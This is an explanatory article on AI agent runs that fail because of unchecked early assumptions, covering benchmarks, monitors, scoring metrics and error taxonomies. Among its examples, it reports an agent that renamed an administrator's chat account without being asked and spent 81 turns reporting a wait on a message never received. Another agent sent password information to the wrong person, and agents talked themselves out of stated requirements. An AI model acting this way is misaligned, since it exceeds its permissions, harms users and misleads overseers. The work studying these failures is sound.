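# Detecting agent trajectories that look productive but rest on false early assumptions

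## Agent runs, and how they are recorded and scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. On a long task it may take dozens or hundreds of actions, many of which depend on earlier ones. Sometimes an agent makes a false assumption near the start and then does careful, consistent work that cannot succeed because of that assumption. Much of the research on this failure concerns coding agents, which leave complete logs and produce work that automatic tests can check.

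One such log comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line agents. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, had to build a website inside a repository (a project folder whose history the program git tracks). At step 2 it wrote that it should find and enter the repository before building anything. It then ran one line to search for the repository's hidden .git folder and move into the folder containing it. The terminal printed nothing. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and the agent continued as though it were now inside the repository.

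The agent was still in /app, the folder where it had started, probably because of how the line was written. If the search finds no repository below the current folder, the line only tells the shell to move to the current folder. That command succeeds and prints nothing, and the agent stays where it was.

At step 6 the agent ran a git command to set up a branch, a separate line of work within a repository, and again the log shows no output. Git ordinarily prints an error outside a repository, so the published excerpt may be abridged. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote every page of the site in /app without an error, and someone who opened the log at step 12 would have seen it competently writing web pages. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when the agent tried to stage the files for saving and git returned the message that this was "not a git repository". Zhao and colleagues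 place the decisive error at step 2 and identify step 6 as the point after which they observed no way to recover.

### What a run consists of

A step is one turn of the agent's work: some written reasoning, an action, and the result that comes back. The full sequence of steps on one attempt at one task is a run, or trajectory. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, write a run of *T* steps as

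τ = (s₁, s₂, …, s_T), with each step s_t = (θ_t, a_t, o_t),

where θ is the thought, *a* the action and *o* the observation, meaning whatever the environment returned. At step 2 of the website run, θ is the remark about finding the repository, *a* is the line typed at the terminal, and *o* is empty. When Rahman and colleagues label steps as correct or incorrect, they judge only the thought and the action. An empty response from a terminal is therefore never a mistake in their scheme, though acting on a wrong reading of it can be.

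A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which researchers call the scaffold or harness, gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or when the run reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

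Scaffolds differ in what they let a model do. The website run used Terminus 2, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes as sending keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open between steps. Zhao and colleagues also ran their models on OpenHands, a larger platform with many tools, and on a lightweight scaffold called MiniSWE. GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks in their comparison under MiniSWE, 39% under Terminus 2 and 45% under OpenHands, so an agent's result depends on both the model and the scaffold.

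The log of a finished run records every command and response, but it doesn't mark the step where the run went wrong. A person has to read the log and decide which step that was, usually knowing how the run ended. In the website run, a reader who has seen the error at step 23 knows to look for the point where the agent should have entered the repository, and can then easily find step 2.

A monitor is a separate model or program that watches a run as it happens and flags trouble. It can read only the prefix, the part of the run that has happened so far. After step 10 of the website run, the prefix contains an empty response at step 2, another at step 6, and several steps of orderly web development. This is arguably enough to suspect a problem, since nothing in the log confirms that the agent ever entered the repository. But no error message points to the problem, and many healthy runs also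 contain commands that print nothing. A judge, or verifier, is a model that grades a run or its steps, usually after the run has ended.

### How benchmarks score a run

The standard tests of coding agents pay no attention to any of this. They look at what the agent leaves behind.

Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. Each task pairs a reported problem with the change the project's developers made to fix it. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes the procedure. The agent receives the report and a snapshot of the code from when the report was filed, and it must produce a patch, a file listing the changes to make. The evaluation software applies the patch to the snapshot and runs the project's tests.

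Each patch is scored with two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass and should keep passing, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) gives the official rule that every test in both groups must pass. A patch that passes nine of ten tests counts as a failure, and so does a run that never produces a valid patch. Later benchmarks in the same family set longer tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, cites SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer, where agents have to explore larger and more complicated projects before they can fix anything.

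Terminal-Bench, the source of the website run, covers a wider range of command-line work, including system administration, data science and security. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computing environment in which the agent works), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, although Zhao and colleagues started from a pool of 240. When the agent stops, the tests check the state of the container. The run passes if the state satisfies them, and the agent gets no credit for intermediate steps. An agent's score is its pass rate, the fraction of tasks it solved. In one experiment on a subset of 36 tasks, GPT-5.5 with Terminus 2 solved 21, a pass rate of 58.3%.

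Scoring the final state makes sense because most tasks allow many routes to a correct result, and the test accepts all of them without anyone having to specify the right steps in advance. The test also takes few resources and gives the same result every time. But it reduces a whole run to what Rahman and colleagues call "a single bit". The website run gets the same mark as a run that stopped after one step. The mark arrives only when the work is over, and it doesn't show that the trouble began at step 2.

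### How long runs have become

If runs were short and few, people could make up for this by reading the logs, which is still just about feasible for benchmark runs. In the collection Rahman and colleagues studied, runs averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench and 33 on Terminal-Bench, and the longest reached 200.

Agents outside benchmarks now work on much larger jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the new models had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (put it into a form that a computer can check) in 30 hours. According to *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days without a break to build an operating system that starts up on a laptop. These times are for whole projects, and a project with a thousand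 sub-agents consists of many runs, any one of which may have been fairly short. Still, sub-agents that rely on one another's output can pass on a wrong assumption much as the steps of a single run do.

The median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds in Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, according to The Decoder. Growth was concentrated in the longest stretches, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Figures called "time horizons" can be much longer, but they measure how hard a task a model can manage, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model has an even chance of completing.

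The number of agent runs is a bigger obstacle to reading them than the length of each run. Vaughan (2026), in *87% Agent, 13% Human*, summarizes a study of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois. Its sample from one week of June 2026 contained 13.5 million sessions and 774.7 million tool calls, or about 57 calls per session. At ten seconds per call, a person reading 2,000 hours a year would need more than a thousand years to read the sample. Even one user's runs can be too much to read. NeuronFeed, reporting on research by OpenAI, described employees whose agents, working in parallel, did more than 60 hours of work a day in total.

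So the reading falls to software, at least in the first instance, and the software can be wrong as well.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose a monitor watches 50 runs that will fail and 50 that will succeed. It flags 25 runs, of which 20 will fail and 5 are false alarms.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Someone who receives a warning can use precision to judge how seriously to take it.

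*Recall* is the share of failing runs that the monitor flagged. Here it flagged 20 of 50, so recall is 40%.

Precision and recall are each easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A monitor that flags all 100 runs has perfect recall but only 50% precision. One that flags a run only after it has clearly failed can have excellent precision and still miss nearly every run it should catch. Neither figure measures how early a warning came, so a monitor may score well on both and still warn too late to help.

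Precision also depends on how common failure is among the runs. In the example, the monitor wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 10%. If only 10 of 100 runs were going to fail, the same monitor, at the same rates, would catch 4 failures and raise 9 false alarms, and its precision would drop from 80% to 31%. Published results also depend on the mix of runs. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested a monitor on prefixes from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, a mix that may not match an actual workload. Unlike the monitor in the example, theirs had to decide whether a run was already past the point of recovery by the end of the prefix, rather than whether it would eventually fail.

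Many predictors give a risk score instead of a yes or no, and someone must then choose the score at which an alarm goes off. *AUROC* measures the scores without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

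For example, three failed runs might have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful runs scores of 0.5 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one failed and one successful run. The failed run has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The predictor has an AUROC of 0.83, but its users still have to choose a threshold for flagging runs. A threshold of 0.55 flags two of the three failures and no successful runs. A threshold of 0.3 flags all three failures and raises one false alarm. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with an interruption, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

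The two runs in a pair can also come from different tasks. If some tasks are much harder than others, a predictor can rank failed runs above successful ones by recognizing the hard tasks, without detecting anything that went wrong in a run. The within-task AUROC prevents this by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model.

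## What counts as a false early assumption

The agent in the website run never tested its belief that it was working inside the repository. An agent has made a false early assumption when all of the following are true:

- The agent relies on a claim about the task or the environment, whether or not it ever writes the claim down.
- The claim is false at that time.
- The agent did not check the claim, although it could have.
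- Later steps depend on the claim, and they would be sensible if it were true.

The website run fits because the agent could have checked its location with one command, pwd, which prints the current folder, and the pages would have been fine in the right place. "Early" has no exact cut-off, since an assumption at step 20 of a 200-step run can spoil as much work as one at step 2 of a 20-step run.

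Researchers have several names for nearly the same thing. Zhao and colleagues call it a "false premise" when an agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment. Rahman and colleagues' codebook has separate entries for assuming an untrue fact and for assuming the state of the environment without checking it. The website run fits both entries.

### A missing program read as missing permission

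Zhao and colleagues illustrate the false premise with a different run. An agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the MiniSWE scaffold had to create a shared directory, /srv/shared, for a research group and set rules for who could use it.

The agent first tried to create the directory with sudo, a program that runs a command with administrator rights. The terminal printed "sudo: not found", which means only that the machine has no such program. The agent wrote that it seemed to lack sudo privileges. At step 2 it tried a line with two commands, one to create the directory without sudo and another to create the research group with sudo, and got the same message.

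The agent had joined the two commands with &&, which makes the shell run the second only if the first succeeds. The error about sudo therefore meant that the first command had worked and that /srv/shared already existed. But at step 3 the agent wrote that it lacked permission to create /srv/shared, and it moved to /tmp/srv/shared. At step 4 it decided that it couldn't create directories in either place. From step 5 to step 10 it built the directory in its own home folder, which was the wrong place, set the group and owner, and applied the correct access rules. It then inspected the result.

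That home folder was /root, which belongs to the administrator account, so the agent almost certainly had full rights from the start and never needed sudo. Listing the contents of /srv or checking which account it was using would have exposed the mistake. If the agent had lacked access to /srv, building the directory in its home folder would have been a fair workaround.

The condition about checking is the least clear-cut in this run. Step 2 in effect tested the agent's belief, and the agent misread the result, so another annotator might reasonably call this a misread output. Zhao and colleagues classify errors by what triggered them, and under their scheme the trigger was the agent's inference that it lacked permission because a program was missing.

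### Errors that resemble it

Zhao and colleagues sort decisive errors into nine types, and the false premise is the most common. The table lists every type except a small remainder called "other" and compares each with a false premise.

| Error type | What happens | Contrast with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acts on an unverified assumption | |
| Specification neglect | The agent ignores or forgets a stated requirement | The instructions contain the right information |
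| Output misreading | The agent misinterprets a command's output or an error message | The false belief comes from a result the agent did look at |
| Ignored signal | The agent continues despite evidence against its assumption | The contrary evidence has already arrived |
| Premature action | The agent acts before basic verification | The haste is the error, even without a definite false belief |
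| Knowledge gap | The agent lacks knowledge of a field, tool or programming interface | A quick look at the environment would not supply what is missing |
| Capability limitation | The agent chooses a reasonable strategy but can't carry it out | The agent's beliefs may all be true |
| Environment blocker | An outside obstacle stops the run | The obstacle is real, whereas in the sudo run the agent imagined it |

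Zhao and colleagues call the first five types epistemic errors: the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information that would have prevented the error. This describes the sudo run better than the website run, where nothing in the log showed the agent's location until step 23 and the agent would have had to check it.

One run can contain several types of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent was using an administrator's account on the company chat, and it renamed that account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. This waiting rested on the false premise that Alex had received the question. Evidence to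 the contrary appeared in the log twice, and the agent ignored it, which added a second type of error, the ignored signal. Renaming the account was a separate error, a bad decision to do something nobody had asked for.

In other cases, the evidence against the assumption is visible before the agent acts on it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was sending people messages about their passwords. It clicked to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the screen still showed the chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. The paper calls this a hallucinated action, meaning one that rests on fabricated or misperceived information, and distinguishes it from actions that are wrong for other reasons, such as unfamiliarity with a program.

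Goal drift is easier to tell apart from a false early assumption, because a drifting agent's work stops serving the task, whereas every page in the website run served it.

Fabrication is closer to a false early assumption. Wang, Wen and colleagues use the term when an agent asserts a fact or result it never observed, or passes a made-up value to a tool. In one of their examples, the agent passed the literal text YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY instead of a working key. An invented fact also becomes a false premise if the agent later relies on it.

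Deliberate deception requires the agent to present as true something it has reason to think false, for instance by forging a passing test. Sometimes the agent's written reasoning contradicts its report, which is good evidence of deception. Without such a contradiction, an outsider can't easily tell deception from an honest mistake.

Some agents notice a requirement and then argue themselves out of it. Wang and Zhang (2026) call this specification satisficing in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. In their example, an agent had to add a method that repaired failed fields in a record "while preserving structured fields" (those that were already correct). It first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which was right, but then chose a design that could also overwrite correct ones, remarking that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely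 acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang found four kinds of reasons for such choices. An agent may reinterpret the requirement, decide that some situations it covers will never arise, settle for a weaker version, or weaken it because it seems to conflict with another requirement. The claim that a situation will never arise is factual, so it can be a false assumption in the full sense, while settling for a weaker version is a choice of standard, which can be bad without being false.

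Wang, Wen and colleagues divide errors up differently, by how the fault entered the run:

- *Specification*: the brief was defective and the agent could not have known.
- *Fabrication*: the agent asserted something it had not observed.
- *Integration*: the agent misread or dropped an observation it had received.
- *Decision*: the agent chose badly with adequate information.
- *Interface*, *environment* and *coordination*: the fault lay in a tool, an external system or a hand-off between agents.

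No kind in this scheme corresponds to the false premise, so false premises end up under several kinds. The sudo run would probably count as integration. The website run could be integration, because the agent read too much into an empty response, or fabrication, because it asserted a location it had never seen. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model, Claude, for the labelling and report that assigning the kinds was the hardest part. Counts of false premises from Zhao and colleagues therefore can't be compared directly with counts of any one kind in this scheme.

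### Four markers of where a run went wrong

Researchers also disagree about which step to mark. In TRAVERSE, their collection of annotated runs, Rahman and colleagues mark the *first mistake*. A step is a mistake if the agent commits to a decision rather than just looking around, the decision is wrong given the evidence the agent has at that moment, and it leads away from a solution. The first mistake is the earliest such step, even if the agent later repairs it.

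Zhao and colleagues define the *decisive error* as the one that determined the run's failure. Annotators choose it after reading the whole run, and it does not have to be the first error.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When, a dataset of failures by teams of agents. They define the *decisive step* through a thought experiment. Take a failed run τ, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

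Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the corrected run. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive step.

Wang, Wen and colleagues define the *origin* as the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. The fault may be in the brief, in which case the agent could have acted reasonably throughout.

These can differ widely. In an invented run, an agent has to convert a shop's price list from dollars to euros. Its instructions name an output folder and tell it to back up the list first.

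- At step 2 the agent sets up the output folder in the wrong place. It corrects this at step 3.
- At step 4 it reads in the shop's documentation that all prices are in dollars, and plans accordingly. The documentation is out of date, and some prices are already in euros.
- At step 6 it skips the backup.
- At step 8 it converts every price, labels every row as euros and overwrites the list.
- At step 11 a test fails. The agent works out what happened, but it has no backup, and nothing left in the list shows which rows were in euros before.

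| Marker | What it picks out | Step |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | The earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence then available | 2 |
| Origin | The point where the fault behind the failure entered | 4 |
| Decisive step | The earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | 6 |
| Decisive error | The error that determined the failure | 8 |

At step 4 the documentation was the best evidence the agent had, so believing it was arguably not a mistake. If the agent had made a backup at step 6, it could have restored the list at step 11 and tried again. Without one, it could not restore the list after step 8. The false early assumption still entered at step 4, because a glance at the currency labels would have exposed it. Only looking for the origin of the error picks out that step.

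An annotator could defend other answers, particularly for the decisive error, which has the loosest definition. Which step is decisive depends on how much of the later run the annotator imagines changing. If they assume every later step becomes correct too, fixing the misplaced folder at step 2 would also make the run succeed.

Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the origins they identified with the human-labeled decisive steps in 88 Who&When runs. The origin was the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 (by a median of three steps) and later in 11. In the runs where it was earlier, the usual reason was that a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it. The labels are also uncertain, since the three Who&When annotators had doubts about 15% to 30% of their own. In 588 of the 2,518 runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent failed but no single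 first mistake could explain the failure.

The names are not standard either. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines a *decisive error* as an action that puts the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that failure is inevitable. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory experiments, uses *first decisive error* for the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the *mistake step* as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

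### Guesses under vague instructions

Many false assumptions begin with an instruction that leaves something out. Suppose a user tells an agent to "use the latest dataset" and there are two candidates. A wrong guess counts as a false early assumption if the agent could have asked the user, but not if it had no one to ask and the files gave no hint, because then it had no way to check.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how guessable missing information is. They removed details from well-specified tasks and ran agents several times on each altered version. They call a missing detail *benign* if the agents succeeded and always reached the same end state, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the end states varied, and *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed. They excluded cases where the removal created a different valid task, as when "find all users between 18 and 34"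 becomes "find all users". An agent can reasonably guess a benign detail but needs to ask about an outcome-critical one.

Asking for missing details helped a good deal in their tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had three attempts at each tool-use task and solved every one when no details were missing. With one detail missing, it solved 60.5% when it couldn't question a simulated user and 73.7% when it could. With two missing, the figures were 38.7% and 80.6%.

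Vague wording can be more dangerous than missing information. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail completely may let the agent notice that something is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of instructions for deploying and running software, found a similar pattern. Agents asked more questions as the target of an action became more ambiguous, but when the purpose was very vague, they went back to guessing or held off without asking. The scaffold also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked at a rate of 31.8% in the Codex scaffold and 10.5% in the OpenCode scaffold, perhaps because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions.

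The same problem affects agents that search the literature and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed scope limits, technical terms or user preferences from detailed research questions. Most often, the three agents they tested gave no sign that they had detected the missing information. When agents did detect it, they usually stated an assumption and continued, and they rarely asked the user. Their reports met fewer of the user's needs, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the references would have done little to reveal that a report answered the wrong question.

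Runs in which the agent stated an assumption still lost quality, and in three of four conditions they lost more than runs in which the agent noticed no ambiguity. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice ambiguity mainly when it is severe, so the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions lowers quality.

Models also commit to answers before they have all the instructions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. It hypothesizes that early answers contain wrong assumptions that conflict with later instructions. But the early and late conversations may have differed in other ways, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

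Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave models the same information with either the ambiguous request or the clarification first. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request did. In their opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review" and the assistant assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed release. The assistant adds the technical causes but keeps the boardroom tone. Because the user's explanation is evidence against the assistant's first reading, the error is from then on an ignored signal. Coding tasks retained more traces of the discarded reading than writing or planning tasks did.

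### Other borderline cases

A user can also supply the false premise, for example by blaming the wrong function in a bug report. *MIRAGE-Bench* includes misleading instructions and goals that look reasonable but are impossible in the environment. If the agent could have discovered the problem by reading the code, it has made a false early assumption, even though the user made the mistake first. If nothing available to the agent would have revealed the problem, the fault is in the specification.

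Some beliefs become false only partway through a trajectory. An agent may confirm at step 3 that a network port is free, and another program may take the port at step 20. This is not a false early assumption, because the belief was true and checked when the agent formed it. The agent may still go wrong later by failing to check the port again, but that mistake would come after step 20 under Rahman and colleagues' evidence-at-the-time rule.

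Many false beliefs do no harm. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the checkable claims about the task, including tentative ones, from the reasoning in 400 coding runs. They had an agent compare each claim with the code and documentation. Of the runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained at least one false claim. Often the coding agent corrected itself, or its patch didn't depend on the claim.

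Other false claims did lead to incorrect patches, as in one run where the agent believed the code already handled every numbered e-mail field, although it handled only the first two. Wang, Huang and colleagues traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims, and correcting such a claim just before submission led the agent to fix the linked defect in 89.0% of cases. But these harmful claims made up only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs, so counting an agent's false statements would be a poor way to find the assumption that caused the failure.

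Finally, an agent hunting for a bug may suspect one component, spend five steps on it, find nothing and turn elsewhere. The suspicion was false, but the agent was checking it and didn't base later work on it. This is ordinary searching, although a monitor may have trouble telling it from a run going wrong if it has seen only those five steps.

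## How often runs fail this way, and how early

False premises caused 30.7% of the 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, more than any other type of error. The team collected 3,843 runs and kept those on 89 tasks, so that they could compare 21 systems (seven models, each on three scaffolds) on the same work. That left 1,794 usable runs, 610 of which succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently read each failed run, checked the evidence and settled the labels. Their agreement on the cause of failure, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But both people saw the same draft labels, which probably raised their agreement.

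Knowledge gaps were the second most common type of decisive error, at 24.0%, and neglect of a stated requirement was third, at 14.9%. The five epistemic types together made up 57.9% of decisive errors, but false premises were only about half of that. The epistemic share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder on OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 on Terminus 2.

These figures are shares of failed runs. About two-thirds of runs failed, so a false premise determined the outcome of roughly one in five of all runs. Some successful runs may also have contained a false premise, since 71% of them recovered from at least one error of some kind. Zhao and colleagues also excluded 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished, including timeouts. An agent working from a wrong assumption might well run out of time, but so might a slow one, so it's hard to know which way the exclusion biases the count.

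### The three time stamps

Zhao and colleagues marked three steps in each failed run: the decisive error (*t*_err); lock-in (*t*_lock), after which they saw no successful recovery; and the first observable sign of failure (*t*_obs).

| Time stamp | Website run | Median across failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error, *t*_err | 2 | 7 |
| Lock-in, *t*_lock | 6 | about 12 |
| First observable sign, *t*_obs | 23 | about 16 |

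The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The *fix window*, *t*_lock − *t*_err, is the time available for a correction. The *observability lag*, *t*_obs − *t*_lock, is how long a locked-in failure stays hidden. In the website run, the fix window was four steps and the observability lag was 17. The lag can be negative because an error message sometimes appears while the agent can still recover.

Lock-in means that the agent didn't recover, though recovery may still have been possible. At step 23, the agent building the website could presumably still have copied its pages into the repository, but it never corrected the run.

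The median fix window was only one step, even though the median error and median lock-in in the table are five steps apart. This can happen when the windows vary widely between runs. For example, if three runs have decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 11 and lock in at steps 22, 7 and 12, the median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, but the windows are 20, 0 and 1 steps, with a median of 1. The real runs were similarly uneven. In 39.1% of them, there was no time to recover after the error, while 239 runs, about a fifth, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A live monitor would therefore have very little time to intervene in a typical run, but much more in a minority of runs.

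The median for the first observable sign, step 16, covers only runs in which one appeared. Agreement on all three time stamps was very high, with a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, of at least 0.94.

### Root and inherited mistakes

Zhao and colleagues assigned one cause to each failure, while Rahman and colleagues looked at every mistake in a run and asked which ones were new. Of their 2,518 runs, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 from BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77 on whether there was one and 0.73 on which step it was. A third person settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained in dispute.

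A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the coding and terminal runs into families. It also classed each one as a *root* mistake, which was new, or a *cascade*, which followed from an earlier mistake. In the website run, the belief formed at step 2 would be a root mistake, and building pages in the wrong folder would be a cascade.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that is root |
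|---|---|---|
| Action (such as invalid or repeated commands) | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning (such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses) | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tool and environment (such as a wrong folder or a missing program) | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |

The five remaining families are small. False early assumptions fall mainly under reasoning and under tool and environment, and most mistakes in those two families are root mistakes. Most faulty actions are consequences of something else, but there are so many that about 1,100 are still root mistakes, compared with about 520 for reasoning and 360 for tool and environment. An agent that never made a false assumption would therefore still introduce many new errors.

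The first mistake in a run is more often a reasoning or planning fault than an action fault. Reasoning and planning together account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while action faults account for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Tool and environment faults also make up a larger share of mistakes early on, at 14% in the first third of a run and about 3% in the last third, perhaps because agents tend to find out early what the machine contains.

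Wrong steps tended to follow other wrong steps. In terminal runs, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. In software engineering runs, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Some of this gap is surely due to one error causing the next. But if some runs are much harder than others, wrong steps will cluster in the hard runs even when none causes another, so the full gap can't be attributed to errors causing later errors.

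A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed moderately well with the first about which mistakes were roots (kappa 0.64), but much less about the 88 detailed categories (kappa 0.30). TRAVERSE therefore can't provide a reliable count of false assumptions to compare with the 30.7% from Zhao and colleagues.

Labeling a mistake as either root or inherited is also crude when it has several causes. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build features in stages, instead uses a graded label that records whether an earlier defect caused a later stage to fail wholly, partly or not at all.

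### Origins in teams of agents

Wang, Wen and colleagues located the origin of failure in 95 runs, mostly by teams of agents. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When. In those 88, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and in 37 the origin came before the step that humans had labelled as decisive.

The most common origin of failure was a wrong decision made with adequate information, which accounted for 42% of the 95 runs. Fabrications accounted for 26%, and misread or dropped observations for 11%. False premises could fall under any of these categories.

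The figure of 0.18 is less impressive than it looks because many of the runs were short. Fifty-nine runs came from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a group of agents, and the median length of these runs was nine steps. In a nine-step run, 0.18 is about the second step. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the fault entered before the group started work, because the manager passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task.

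Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude for the labelling, so they report no agreement figure between human annotators. But in 59% of the Who&When runs, the origin Claude labelled was within one step of the decisive step that humans had labelled.

They also found a different problem in the Who&When data. Of its 58 hand-crafted runs, which come from a system called Magentic-One, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

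Wang, Wen and colleagues found the crashes with a text search of all 184 Who&When runs, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. An agent may still have made a serious error before the crash, and the human label may correctly identify it. But nobody can tell from these logs whether the agents would have recovered if the run had continued, so Who&When is weaker evidence about which early errors are fatal.

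### Whether errors come early

The results from TRAVERSE are more mixed than those of the three studies so far, which might suggest that runs usually go wrong near the beginning. In failed terminal runs, the median first mistake came at step 7, the same step as the median decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' study. In failed SWE-bench runs, which had a median length of only 23 steps, it came at step 14. Rahman and colleagues also found first mistakes spread over a wide range of steps, so always guessing an early step would be a poor way to find them.

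The matching results on terminal runs don't independently confirm each other, because both studies drew on a public collection called CodeTracer. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of their data from it.

Search agents seem to go wrong later still. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,243 failed runs in which an agent had to answer a hard question by searching the web. They marked the earliest step that established the cause of each failure, and 45.9% of these steps fell in the final third of the run. One person labelled each run, starting from a language model's suggestions, and the collection includes only failures whose cause an annotator could find in the log. Part of the difference may arise because reading a web page changes nothing outside the agent, so an agent with a wrong theory can usually drop it at any point before it commits to an answer.

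All of these labels depend on someone's judgement about a log. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the damage directly. They took failed SWE-bench runs, rebuilt the environment as it had been at various steps, and let the agent continue from each point many times. The share of attempts that succeeded estimates

V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, remaining steps),

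where h_t is the history of the run up to step *t*. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop, V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). In one run the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned its attention to the wrong part of the code. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. After it, none of 32 did.

Across 47 failed runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through. In 35 of those runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first code edit. For a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, the median was 27% across 60 runs. These measurements are the best evidence that errors come early, because they don't rely on a reader's hindsight.

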